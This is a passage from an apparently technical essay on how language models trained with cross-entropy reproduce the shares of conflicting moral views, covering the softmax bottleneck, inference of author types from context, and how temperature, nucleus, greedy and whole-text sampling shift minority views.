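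The parallelogram is only approximate in real models, so the limit is looser. In the paper's numerical example, the mismatch has length 0.01 and the context vector has length at most 20. The two sums of scores can then differ by at most 0.2, so the two products of probabilities can differ by a factor of at most 1.22. With a larger mismatch, the constraint soon becomes too loose to matter.

To see whether the problem arises in practice, Chang and McCallum trained the small version of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, on sentences with two possible endings. In one test sentence, someone who has visited Paris and Germany is about to name the place they love more. The ordinary softmax gave "Paris" a probability of 89%, "France" 4.5% and "Germany" 3.3%. Their design, which uses several context vectors, gave "Paris" 54% and "Germany" 39%. But they had frozen the token vectors to stop the model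 from memorising the training pairs, so training couldn't help the ordinary softmax by moving those vectors apart.

Their results on ProtoQA, a set of questions with a spread of acceptable answers, are more relevant to moral disagreement. One question asks what people usually do before leaving for work (43% shower, 30% breakfast). The extra vectors made little difference on this test. When the researchers compared ten generated answers with the human ones, the new design scored 45.4% and the ordinary softmax scored 45.0%, a gap within the margin of error.

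The worst case for stance words would be a vector for "complicated" that lay exactly halfway between those for "fine" and "wrong". Its score would then always be the mean of their scores, so its probability would be the geometric mean of theirs, $\sqrt{q(\text{fine})\,q(\text{wrong})}$. The closest such a model can get to 60/30/10, as measured by cross-entropy, is about 49/19/31. This triples the probability of the compromise answer, so the softmax again behaves something like the single bell curve.

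This geometry is invented, and a small change breaks it. To reach 60/30/10, the score of "complicated" must drop 1.45 below the mean of the other two. If the context vector has length 20, the vector of "complicated" only needs to lie about 0.07 off the line between the other two vectors. Turning the context vector in that direction will also change the scores of other tokens, which may make other predictions worse. But "complicated" differs from "fine" and "wrong" in length, grammar and typical use, so its vector is unlikely to lie within 0.07 of that line.

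### Does the bottleneck matter in current models?

Theoretical work suggests that the limit on what a softmax can express is fairly harmless for the most common answers. Basri and Jacobs (2026), in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens*, show that even with randomly chosen token vectors, a model can give accurate probabilities to a rather large number of its top tokens while getting the long tail wrong. A split between three stance words is an easy case by this standard. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that vectors with only two entries are enough to give the single most probable token its correct probability, however large the vocabulary.

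*Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data* also gives evidence against the conjecture that language has too high a rank. It compares Pythia, a family of open models, with word counts from the Pile, their training text. Its author, Zachary Izzo, took about 84,000 strings from the Pile and fitted their next-token distributions with freely chosen vectors of 2,560 entries, the size used in one of the Pythia models. These vectors fit the distributions far more closely than any trained model in the family did, including the largest. Izzo leaves open whether this would hold for many more strings, but on his sample the bottleneck can't explain most of the mismatch between the models and the Pile.

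Some researchers doubt that the limit is harmless. Chang, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word Distribution*, reported that even a model as large as GPT-3.5 had not fully solved the problem. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Copy-Paste Language Models*, gave models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters a second output layer that copies words from the context. The models improved at every size and also got better at predicting words that they didn't copy. The researchers attribute this less to what a softmax can express than to how well it learns.

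In the last section, training pushed each token's score by the difference between the model's probability and the authors' share. There is one push per token, but only $d$ numbers pass back through the output layer to the rest of the network. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of the size of the combined push disappears at this point in models from GPT-2 to Qwen 3. They also invented a language in which every text repeats a single symbol. A network with vectors of 576 entries could easily represent this pattern, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 symbols it failed to learn it at any learning rate they tried.

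This is less of a threat to a view held by 10% of authors than it sounds, because the part of the training signal that raises the probability of the word an author actually wrote keeps its direction, and much of the damage is noise on improbable tokens. The bottleneck mainly makes training less efficient. It doesn't move the minimum of the loss for a three-way split, but it makes a real model less certain to reach it.

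Izzo found that, among strings that occur at least 10,000 times in the Pile, the largest Pythia model fitted worst where the text was most divided, with a rank correlation of 0.81 between the entropy of the data and the model's error. Moral controversies are also divided contexts, but the worst examples were fragments of code and markup, some with an entropy near 6 nats, equivalent to a choice between about 400 equally likely tokens. The meat example has an entropy of only 0.9 nats. The fit also improved with longer inputs, and most moral arguments supply plenty of context. Any harm to stance words is therefore most likely to be some distortion of each camp's share, rather than a merger of the camps. Chang and McCallum mention such a distortion. If 60% of the characters in a corpus are male, the geometry of the word vectors might force a model to give male characters a share above 60%.

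### Probability on text that nobody would write

A limited model's tendency to include too much, described in the last section, is called *over-generalisation*. Izzo measured a clear example with the tag "&lt;type&gt;", which occurs 18,562 times in the Pile. The real continuations are about as varied as a choice between 47 equally likely tokens, while the largest Pythia model's predictions are as varied as a choice between about 970. Izzo notes that when a model fails to match the data distribution, it tends to be very uncertain instead of confidently wrong.

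A small excess of probability on implausible tokens adds up over a long text. Aboulalaâ considers a model that puts 3% of its probability on such tokens at each step, which raises the loss by only 0.03 nats per token. But if the program samples 500 tokens from the unaltered distribution, the chance of avoiding every implausible one is $0.97^{500}$, or about one in four million. One stray token can also spoil what follows, because the model conditions later tokens on it.

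For moral text, the result could be a position that no camp holds, such as the claim that eating beef is wrong but eating cattle is fine. Such a claim comes from the small amount of probability that the model gives to sentences nobody writes, not from averaging two views. It doesn't show that the camps' own sentences have become less distinct.

MixCE, a training method from 2023, grew out of this complaint. It adds a second term to the ordinary loss, the *reverse cross-entropy*:

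$$H(q,p) = -\sum_x q(x)\log p(x)$$

Like reverse KL, this term is large when the model produces text people rarely write. Nobody knows the true probability of a whole text, so the method has to approximate it.

The remedy makes implausible text rarer, but it also shrinks the share of minority views. Unlike reverse KL, reverse cross-entropy leaves out the model's own entropy, so it is lowest when the model always gives the most common answer, even if the model has the capacity to match the authors perfectly. In the meat example, with equal weight on the two terms and exact probabilities, the best distribution is about 76/20/4, so the 10% view loses more than half of its share.

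### Shares of text, not of people

Even if a model reaches the minimum, the shares it reproduces are not shares of the public, because the empirical next-token distribution counts stretches of text, not people. Suppose a hundred people divide 60/30/10 over eating meat, and the thirty who think it wrong write five posts each while everyone else writes one. If each post contains the phrase "Eating meat is morally" once, followed by its author's view, then 150 of the 220 continuations, or about 68%, come from 30% of the people.

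| Answer | People | Posts | Share of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "fine" | 60 | 60 | 27% |
| "wrong" | 30 | 150 | 68% |
| "complicated" | 10 | 10 | 5% |

A perfectly trained model would answer "wrong" about two times in three. People who hold a view but never write about it have no weight.

The relevant counts are those in the text that developers train on. If a filter for abusive language removed half of the posts that say "wrong", the shares would become 41%, 52% and 7%, although nobody had changed their mind. An article copied by two hundred websites counts two hundred times unless developers remove duplicates. Even then, the data doesn't count each person equally, since five different posts by the same blogger all remain. Developers also double a source's weight if they show it to the model twice.

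Cross-entropy training neither favors nor suppresses compromise views. If most people find a moral question complicated but only people with firm views write about it, the model will rarely answer that it is complicated. Conversely, encyclopedias and textbooks describe both sides without choosing, and a training set with a lot of such prose would teach a model to hedge. Before attributing a pretrained model's caution to averaging, one would have to check how often its training text was cautious.

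The argument's most serious limit is that in most contexts, the model has no mix of continuations to copy. Izzo points out that a string of even 20 tokens will seldom occur twice in the Pile, so around 99% of randomly sampled training positions would have only one recorded continuation. To minimise training loss at these positions, a model would have to assign 100% probability to the word the author wrote. A model that did this would have memorised individual authors' text, and its output would contain no spread of views.

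Real models don't do this. The phrase "there are some pretty serious challenges, like" occurs once in the Pile, and the largest Pythia model spreads its probability for the next token over hundreds of tokens. The model therefore doesn't reach the minimum on the training text, but spreading probability this way also makes it useful on text it has never seen. After a new sentence about eating meat, its probabilities for "fine" and "wrong" come from what it has learned in similar contexts.

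## Theory and experiment: how a model keeps each author's views together across a text

A model could reproduce moral views in the right proportions and still write essays that no author would write. Suppose 60% of authors are consequentialists, who judge an act by its results, and 40% are duty-based, who hold that some acts, such as lying, are wrong whatever the results. Each author writes one text containing ten moral verdicts, and the two camps disagree on every verdict. A model that ignores everything earlier in the text and gives the consequentialist verdict a probability of 60% each time would match the overall proportions, but only about 0.6% of its texts would follow one camp throughout, and the rest would mix the two.

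Such a model has a needlessly high loss of 0.673 nats on each verdict, or 6.73 nats per text. A model that takes the earlier verdicts into account also has a loss of 0.673 nats on the first verdict, but zero on the other nine, because the first verdict reveals the author's camp. The proof that matching the data gives the lowest loss applies to each context separately, and the authors who would continue a text that has already condemned a white lie are not representative of all authors.

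### The posterior over authors

Suppose there are several types of author. Type $k$ writes a share $w_k$ of the texts, begins a text with $c$ with probability $p_k(c)$, and continues it with token $x$ with probability $p_k(x \mid c)$. Dividing the probability of "$c$ followed by $x$" by the probability of $c$ gives the distribution that the model has to match:

$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_k P(k \mid c)\, p_k(x \mid c), \qquad P(k \mid c) = \frac{w_k\, p_k(c)}{\sum_j w_j\, p_j(c)}$$

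$P(k \mid c)$ is the *posterior* probability of type $k$, that type's share of the texts that begin with $c$. The formula on the right is Bayes' rule. The result is still an arithmetic mean of the authors' distributions, but its weights now change with every word.

Take the 60/40 split again, but with authors who are less predictable. A text about white lies opens with "A promise to be honest has no exceptions." Suppose a consequentialist would write this opening with probability 0.05 and a duty-based author with probability 0.40. (Real sentences are far less probable than that, but only the ratio matters.)

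| | Consequentialist | Duty-based |
|---|---|---|
| Share before the first sentence | 60% | 40% |
| Probability of writing that sentence | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| Share after the first sentence | 16% | 84% |
| Probability of writing "wrong" next | 0.2 | 0.9 |

The text continues, "So lying to spare a friend's feelings is". For simplicity, assume both types are equally likely to write this phrase. The model should now give "wrong" a probability of 0.16 × 0.2 + 0.84 × 0.9, or 79%. Without the opening sentence, the correct probability would have been 48%, and a model that still gave 48% would have an excess loss of 0.20 nats at this word.

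The next word shifts the weights again. If it is "wrong", the duty-based share rises to 96%. If it is anything else, the share falls back to 40%, because a consequentialist is eight times as likely as a duty-based author to write some other word, which cancels the eightfold evidence from the opening sentence. So a well-fitted model keeps weight on several possible authors at the start and drops them as the text rules them out.

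A common name for such a type is *persona*, as in the persona selection model. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents.

The formula describes the best output, but not whether or how a network can compute it. Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber (2026) address part of this question in *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model*. In their mathematical model of text, each next-token probability is a product of two factors. One reflects the language in general, which a network can learn from all documents together. The other depends on a hidden context that differs between documents, so the network has to estimate it from the document at hand. They prove bounds on the error of a transformer (the type of network behind current language models) that minimises cross-entropy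 without access to the hidden context. The bounds cover only the last token of each document, and the model of text is deliberately simple.

### An encyclopedia whose authors disagree

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) tests the idea with an invented encyclopedia. Its world consists of logical propositions, such as "cats are mammals". A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe both sets, including the contradictions. Each type makes up a third of the authors. Each article has one author and lists ten propositions that the author believes.

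Andreas generated 10,000 articles and trained a small LSTM on them. An LSTM is an older type of neural network that reads text one token at a time and updates a running summary after each one. In this case the summary was a list of 512 numbers. The articles had markers for their beginning and end but none for their author.

He then had the trained model write articles. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and 36% only with an O-type author. The model therefore kept to one set of propositions in 64% of its articles, close to the two thirds in its training data. A model that matched the frequency of every proposition but ignored the earlier text would do so in only 0.2%, assuming the two sets are equally large and don't overlap.

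Andreas also tested whether the network's running summary encodes the type of author. He trained a *probe*, a simple linear classifier, to predict the type from the summary at the fifth token, and it was right for 98% of new articles. This may be the highest accuracy possible. If each proposition is a single token, an O-type author's first five propositions will all come from the same set one time in sixteen, and the author will then be indistinguishable from an A-type or B-type author. That limits accuracy to about 98%.

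A successful probe doesn't prove that the network uses the information. In *Represented but misread* (2026), probes could tell AI-written from human-written text using a language model's internal activations, but the model didn't use this information when answering questions about authorship. Simple word counts also separated the two kinds of text, so the probes had not found anything peculiar to the model. Andreas's last test checked whether the network trained on his encyclopedia used its information about the author. He set the network's initial summary to the average summary of A-type articles, and 89% of the articles it then wrote were A-type and 11% were O-type. Changing the network's internal record of the author therefore changed what it wrote, although he had never trained it to take such instructions.

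### Real moral writing is messier

The encyclopedia shows that next-token training on unlabelled, contradictory text can be enough for a network to separate the authors and keep each one's views together, even when some authors are incoherent. But its types are much cleaner than any real moral camp. Real authors share most of their views with their opponents, and their views come in degrees. A defence of euthanasia may begin with two pages on the case against it, and a forum thread changes author every few lines. A model of such text has to infer who is speaking at each point and whether they hold the view they are stating.

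Andreas makes a similar point about his own toy experiment. People write to achieve goals, he says, and their beliefs are too complicated to list as propositions. Real models also infer authors less reliably than his did. He quotes a GPT-3 sample whose narrator had never eaten grilled cheese before their mother died, but remembers her always making it for them as a child. No single author would mean both, so the posterior over authors had failed to keep the text consistent.

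Product reviews are closer to natural disagreement, because thousands of people contradict one another about the same product while each review is mostly consistent. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. One number in the network's internal state tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted whether the rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Fixing that number at its highest or lowest value made the generated reviews positive or negative. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) reports something similar for political opinion in models that had already undergone post-training. Altering the output of selected attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, shifted the models' political leaning in several languages.

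These results show that models make this inference on real text as well as artificial text. But liking a blender is a much simpler attitude than holding a Kantian view of ethics, so the results don't establish that a model can identify moral theories.

### Which views go together

A model may have to predict an author's view on fur from the author's stated view on eating meat, even if the training data contains nothing that author wrote about fur. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, studied this kind of generalisation in a small transformer trained on arithmetic. Each equation started with a label for its author. Each operator had two interpretations, one of which the researchers designated as true, and authors differed in which one they usually used.

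Four of the seven authors never used the last of the four operators in training, so the model had to infer how they interpreted it. In one version, two of the other three authors were truthful throughout and one was untruthful throughout. Of the four authors, the model gave true answers for the one who had been truthful about the other three operators and false answers for the one who had been untruthful about them. This pattern broke down in another version, where the three fully observed authors were each truthful about a different pair of operators, with little overlap. The model gave false answers even for the most truthful of the four, because the fully observed author most similar to that one held a false view of the last operator.

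If moral views work the same way, a model will use an author's view on meat to predict their view on fur only if authors in its training text who agree about one tend to agree about the other. If they do, the model will make the wrong prediction about a person who gave up meat for the climate but likes leather shoes, at least until that person mentions the shoes.

Joshi and colleagues also found that probes could read both the true and the false answer from the model just before it answered, whichever author it was imitating. Accuracy was between 79% and 100%, compared with 24% to 48% for the answer to an unrelated operation. They conclude that the model computes both answers and then outputs the one that fits the author. On this account, a model writing as a vegan also computes the farmer's answer. However, the authors were labelled, so the model did not have to recognise them from the text,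 which is the hard part of the task.

### Training on answers that are known to conflict

Two experiments from 2026 mixed conflicting answers in known proportions. They give different pictures of how faithfully training reproduces those proportions.

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that matches this data should give each side half of the probability. The models came close to this when all the wrong solutions to a type of problem followed one consistent false rule. The correct solutions got 48.8% in a model of 86 million parameters, and between 49.3% and 50.7% in models of 418 million to 3 billion. When the errors were random, the correct solutions got 59.0% in the 86-million-parameter model.

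Correct solutions therefore had no advantage over errors that followed a consistent false rule, but unpredictable errors lost part of their share. One consistent false rule, which altered only the first multiplication in a problem, was an exception. It lost share to the correct solutions, and Krestnikov has no explanation for this. For moral views, the overall pattern suggests that a camp whose verdicts follow from a principle would keep its share better than a collection of idiosyncratic verdicts. That is an extrapolation from a single-author preprint about algebra and arithmetic.

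The other experiment used real opinions. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) took American survey questions on which the majorities of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, disagree. They built eleven training sets in which one group's share of the answers rose from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and fine-tuned three pretrained models on them. Even with ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which normally uses cross-entropy, the models gave the more common group's answers more often than the training examples did.

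The main measure counts only each model's most probable answer and leaves out any minority view it has learned, which could have produced part of this pattern. But the researchers found the same pattern when they used the full distribution of answers, and when they tested the models on their own training examples. This is evidence against the idea that cross-entropy training reliably produces the right proportions. How far it applies to pretraining is uncertain, since fine-tuning on a few thousand variants of survey questions is very different from learning to predict trillions of tokens.

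Liu and colleagues also tested the models on questions that the training sets didn't cover. The models' answers still moved towards those of the group that dominated the training set, though less strongly. So the models had learned something about what kind of person was answering, as the author-type account predicts, and not just answers to individual questions.

### Inferring a source the model has never met

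Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that if each training sequence comes from a single source, and the sources differ, a model trained to predict the next token must learn to adapt to the sequence in front of it. They argue that this ability is more general than recognising passages the model has seen before, which a sceptic might suggest is all that happens when a model seems to infer a text's author. The model's loss will fall as the context grows, and their theory predicts by how much. They confirmed this on synthetic data.

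Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, took the idea to an extreme by training a 300-million-parameter model only on artificial "languages". Each language was a small random network of interacting nodes that emitted one byte (one of 256 possible values) at a time. Every training sequence came from a new language that never appeared again, so the model could lower its loss only by working out the current language from the bytes so far. The best predictor in this setting has the same formula as the posterior over authors, with languages in place of author types.

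The researchers then gave the model Wikipedia articles in six real languages, without changing its parameters. At first it did no better than random guessing, which has a loss of 8 bits per byte (a bit is 0.69 nats). After a million bytes of context, the loss was between 0.9 and 2.4 bits per byte, depending on the language. The model didn't improve on the binary digits of π, where the earlier digits contain no usable pattern.

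This rules out memorised text as the explanation, since the model was never trained on any real language. It is only indirect evidence about moral views, because the artificial languages had no authors and expressed no opinions. A million bytes is also about 200,000 English words, far longer than most arguments about meat. But an ordinary language model has an easier task, because it has already learned English and usually needs only to identify which of many familiar kinds of author wrote the text.

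### How a prompt shifts the posterior

A prompt becomes the start of the text, and the model's next-token distribution depends on who would plausibly have written that text or appeared in it. Andreas gives an example in which a few words of description determine which of two conflicting beliefs GPT-3 writes. Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf being dropped in a vacuum chamber. If the prompt calls Pat a physicist, the model has Pat predict that they will fall at the same rate. If it says that Pat has never seen the demonstration, the model has Pat expect the bowling ball to land first.

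Descriptions of an author's background can work in the same way. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) interprets earlier studies as evidence that language models map a context, including demographic clues, to plausible beliefs and choices. Even when a question mentions nobody, its wording gives some evidence about who is asking. "Is it wrong to slaughter animals for food?" and "Is it OK to have a steak now and then?" raise the same moral issue, but different people tend to ask them, and different texts tend to follow.

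Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. With two types of author, it is easiest to write in terms of log-odds:

$$\log\frac{P(1\mid c)}{P(2\mid c)} = \log\frac{w_1}{w_2} + \log\frac{p_1(c)}{p_2(c)}$$

The first term on the right is the model's estimate before the prompt, and the second is the evidence in the prompt. Suppose that only 1% of authors are moral nihilists, who think that nothing is right or wrong, and that a nihilist is three times as likely as anyone else to write each nihilist answer in the prompt. If the answers count as independent evidence, the probability that the author is a nihilist rises to 8% after two of them, 45% after four and 88% after six. The curve is S-shaped, so a user may see almost no effect from the first examples and then a sudden change.

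Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found such curves in an assistant model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their prompts contained up to 128 questions about whether the assistant would agree with a statement, each answered as a particular persona would. The personas included a moral nihilist and a psychopath. Half of the matching answers were "yes" and half "no", so the model couldn't match the persona by always answering "yes". The probability of answering in line with the persona rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off.

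A formula that adds prior log-odds to accumulated evidence predicted these probabilities with a correlation of 0.98 on data not used to fit it. The fitted evidence grew more slowly than the number of examples, so the examples weren't quite independent evidence. Adding a vector to the network's internal activations shifted the whole curve, much as a change in the prior would.

The close fit is evidence that the model behaves as if it were updating a posterior, but other mechanisms could also produce S-shaped curves. The same uncertainty applies to *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026), which asked a model to judge, while playing various personas, whether it had written a text. The answers correlated with the predictions of Bayesian inference, but the paper did not identify circuits that would carry it out. Post-training also shapes an assistant's prior by suppressing personas such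 as the nihilist, so we can't infer from the assistant's curves how common nihilists were in the pretraining text.

The posterior over authors also keeps updating as the model generates text, so the first word it generates that favors one side can largely determine which author's views the rest of the text follows.

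## Theory: how decoding turns a spread of views into one answer

The decoding rule, which turns the model's probabilities into text, chooses that first word and every word after it. If a model has learned a 60/40 split perfectly, the majority's view may appear in 55% of its answers, in all of them or in none, depending on the rule.

### Sampling from the unaltered distribution

The simplest rule, called *ancestral sampling* or sampling at temperature 1, draws each token with the probability that the model gave it. Aboulalaâ compares this to throwing a dart at a line divided into one piece per possible token, each piece as long as that token's probability. The program throws a new dart for each token it generates.

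Each throw concerns only the next token, but the finished text is an exact draw from the model's distribution over whole texts. The probability of a whole text is the product

$$q(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} q(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

and the chance that the darts land on $x_1$, then on $x_2$, and so on to the end is the same product.

A stance's share is the total probability of all the texts that take it, so sampling produces each stance at its share, wherever in the text the stance appears. Suppose half of a model's answers about eating meat begin with "I" and half with "Eating", and that 70% of the first group and 50% of the second say eating meat is fine. In the long run, 60% of sampled answers will say it is fine, because 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6.

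The split between views shows up only across many answers. If the majority's true share is 60%, usually between 50 and 70 of 100 sampled answers will take its side. Ancestral sampling also produces an implausible token in almost every long text, so developers often alter the probabilities before sampling.

### Temperature and greedy decoding

*Temperature* is a number $T$ by which the program divides every score before the softmax. This raises each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

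$$q_T(x)=\frac{q(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y q(y)^{1/T}}$$

Sampling at temperature $T$ raises the odds between two possible answers to the power $1/T$. A 60/40 split has odds of 1.5 to 1. At $T = 0.5$, the odds become 1.5², or 2.25 to 1, which gives the majority answer a probability of about 69%.

As $T$ approaches zero, the share of the most probable token approaches 100%. *Greedy decoding* takes that token at every step. Setting $T$ to exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so programs normally decode greedily instead.

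| Decoding rule | Majority view | Minority view |
|---|---|---|
| $T = 2$ | 55% | 45% |
| $T = 1$ | 60% | 40% |
| $T = 0.5$ | 69% | 31% |
| $T = 0.2$ | 88% | 12% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |

Smaller minorities lose a larger fraction of their share. The 60/30/10 split from the earlier sections becomes 78/20/2 at $T = 0.5$. At $T = 0.2$, the majority view gets 97% of answers, and "complicated", the 10% view, appears about once in 8,000.

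Temperatures above 1 make minority views more likely relative to the majority view, but they also make nonsense more likely. The 55% figure applies only if the model has two tokens to choose from. Suppose instead that it divides 97% of its probability 60/40 between two stance words and spreads the other 3% evenly over 50,000 implausible tokens. At $T = 2$, the implausible tokens would together get about 97% of the probability. Real models don't spread the remainder evenly, so the effect is smaller but in the same direction.

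The role of temperature is easier to see in another way of drawing tokens, in which the program adds a random number to each score and takes the token with the highest total. Aboulalaâ shows that this selects each token with exactly its softmax probability if the random numbers come from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve. Temperature sets the size of the random numbers relative to the scores. At high temperature, they often lift a less probable token to the top. At zero temperature, they vanish and the program takes the token with the highest score.

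### Top-k and nucleus sampling

Temperature never reduces a probability to zero, but two other common rules, *top-k sampling* and *nucleus sampling* (or top-p sampling), do. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) credits top-k sampling to Fan and co-authors (2018) and nucleus sampling to Holtzman and co-authors (2020).

Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens, discards the others and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. With $k = 2$, the 60/30/10 split becomes 67/33/0. A $k$ of 3 or more would keep all three stance words, but a fixed $k$ works badly in some contexts. Aboulalaâ points out that a fixed $k$ keeps many implausible tokens after "The capital of France is" and may discard good ones after "The story begins with".

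Nucleus sampling lets the number of candidate tokens vary. The program goes down the list from the most probable token, adding up probabilities until the total reaches a threshold $p$, often between 0.9 and 0.95. It discards the tokens further down and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1.

With a 70/26/4 split and a threshold of 0.95, the first two views add up to 96%, which is enough, so the program discards the third and rescales the others to 73/27. The third view will never appear in that position, however many answers a user draws, even though one author in 25 holds it.

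A threshold of 0.95 can't remove a token with a probability above 5%, because the tokens ranked above it would then add up to less than 95%. Nucleus sampling alone therefore keeps the 10% view in the meat example, but combining it with a low temperature can remove that view. According to Aboulalaâ, the Chinese company DeepSeek reports settings of $T = 0.6$ and $p = 0.95$ for its models. Applied to 60/30/10, this temperature alone gives about 73/23/4, which keeps "complicated" as a possible answer. But the first two answers now add up to 96%, so nucleus sampling removes "complicated" and leaves 76/24.

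The order of the two steps also matters. Programs usually apply temperature first. If they applied the nucleus rule first, all three answers would pass, and "complicated" would keep its 4% after the temperature step.

A less common rule, *typical sampling*, can even remove the majority answer. It keeps tokens whose negative log probability is close to the entropy of the distribution, on the theory that human text is neither as predictable as possible nor random. The entropy of the 60/30/10 split is 0.90 nats. "Wrong", at 1.20 nats, is closer to this than "fine", at 0.51. If the maximum allowed distance is 0.35 nats, only "wrong" remains.

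Most users can't check which decoding rules produced an answer. Aboulalaâ says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set the temperature to 1 by default for programmers who use their models, but don't disclose the settings of their own chat products. Several leading models now accept only the default sampling settings.

### When greedy decoding picks the minority view

In the 60/40 table, greedy decoding always gave the majority's view because each view corresponded to one token. But in ordinary prose, people who agree can start their answers differently, and greedy decoding compares the openings individually, without adding up the probabilities of those that lead to the same view.

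Suppose a user asks, "Is eating meat wrong?" Answers that defend eating meat have 60% of the model's probability, with 20% each for those that begin with "No", "Not" and "Humans". Answers that condemn it have the other 40%, and they all begin with "Yes". "Yes" is therefore the most probable first word, so greedy decoding gives the less probable view every time.

| Decoding rule | "Yes" (minority view) | "No", "Not" and "Humans" together (majority view) |
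|---|---|---|
| $T = 2$ | 32% | 68% |
| $T = 1$ | 40% | 60% |
| $T = 0.5$ | 57% | 43% |
| $T = 0.2$ | 91% | 9% |
| Greedy | 100% | 0% |

The two views draw level at a temperature of about 0.63. More generally, if a view has a share $s$ divided equally among $m$ openings, its weight before rescaling is

$$m\left(\frac{s}{m}\right)^{1/T}$$

At $T = 1$, the number of openings a view has doesn't affect its weight. Below 1, a view loses weight when its probability is split among more openings. Elections with one vote per voter have the same flaw, because three similar candidates can split 60% of the vote and lose to a fourth with 40%.

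A compromise view can also become the model's answer in this way. In the 60/30/10 split, suppose that the people who find the question complicated all start with "It", as in "It depends". If those who think eating meat is fine split evenly among eight other openings, and those who think it is wrong split evenly among another four, each of these openings has a probability of 7.5%, and "It" is the most probable at 10%. Greedy decoding would then give the hedged answer every time. To a user, this would look exactly like a model that had averaged everyone's views into a compromise, but the model's distribution would still be 60/30/10.

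A researcher can avoid the problem by instructing the model to answer only "A" or "B", which gives each view a single token. But this measures only the model's answers to a multiple-choice question, and the model may favor the other view when it writes freely. A researcher can also sample many complete answers at $T = 1$ and count how many take each view.

### Sharpening each token or whole texts

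Low temperature makes a model's most probable next tokens more probable and its least probable ones less so, but it doesn't always do the same for longer texts. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, contrast ordinary low-temperature sampling with the *power distribution*, which raises the probability of each whole text to a power $\alpha$ and rescales once, over all possible texts. They call it a common misconception that sampling each token at temperature $1/\alpha$ gives the same result.

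For example, suppose a model answers "Yes" with a probability of 0.4, always followed by the same stock sentence about animal suffering. It answers "No" with a probability of 0.6, followed by one of six equally likely reasons, so each of the six "No" texts has a probability of 0.1.

At $T = 0.5$, the program squares the probabilities of the openings, which gives 0.16 for "Yes" and 0.36 for "No". After rescaling, "No" has 69%. Squaring the probabilities of whole texts instead gives 0.16 for the "Yes" text and 0.01 for each of the six "No" texts, or 0.06 in total, so "Yes" has 73% after rescaling.

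| Method | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered sampling | 40% | 60% |
| $T = 0.5$ at each token | 31% | 69% |
| Squaring whole-text probabilities | 73% | 27% |

The discrepancy comes from the rescaling. A proof in *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) writes the probability of a text under per-token sharpening as

$$r(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\frac{q(x_1,\dots,x_n)^{\alpha}}{\prod_t Z_t}$$

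where $Z_t$ is the sum by which the program divides at step $t$. This matches the power distribution only if the product of these sums is the same for every text. In the example, both kinds of answer share a first sum of 0.52. The second sum is 1 after "Yes", where only one continuation exists, but 6 × (1/6)², or 1/6, after "No". Dividing by 1/6 multiplies the weight of each "No" text by six, which cancels the penalty for having six different reasons.

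Both methods therefore put a view at a disadvantage if its supporters express it in varied ways. Variety among the openings affects the choice of opening under both methods, but variety later in the text affects that choice only under whole-text sharpening. In the earlier case of three openings against one, the two methods would give the same result if each opening had a single continuation.

Users nearly always get the per-token version, because sampling from the power distribution takes a lot of computation. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) explains that choosing even one token from it exactly would require summing over every possible completion. Karan and Du approximate it by writing a text, picking a random position, rewriting everything from there on, and keeping the old or new version by a rule that favours the more probable one. Repeating this many times took nearly nine times as many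 tokens as ordinary generation in their main tests.

On 500 competition mathematics problems, a pretrained model solved 49.6% with unaltered sampling, 69.0% at low temperature and 74.8% with whole-text sharpening. Mathematics problems have right answers, and the model's more probable texts were more often correct. We should not expect the same benefit on moral questions, where whole-text sharpening may just favour the view with the most standardised wording.

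Greedy decoding doesn't find the most probable whole text either. In the example, it starts with "No" because that opening has a probability of 60%, compared with 40% for "Yes". It then produces a text with a probability of 10%, although the "Yes" text has a probability of 40%. *Beam search* reduces this problem by keeping several of the most probable partial texts at each step. If it kept two in this example, it would keep both openings and end with the "Yes" text. Aboulalaâ says that beam search has disappeared from conversational systems because the most probable text is often short, repetitive or bland.

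### How one token commits the rest of the text

Ordinary decoding doesn't revise earlier tokens. Once the model has written "Yes", the posterior over authors shifts towards people who condemn eating meat, and the 60% who would have defended it have little influence on the rest of the answer.

An answer can still reverse its stance after the opening ("Yes, some people think so, but they're mistaken"). Suppose 5% of answers that begin with "Yes" do this at $T = 1$, and that the reversal depends on a single token. At $T = 0.5$, only 0.3% will. Low temperature therefore affects both the choice of opening and the chance of a later reversal, which it makes less likely.

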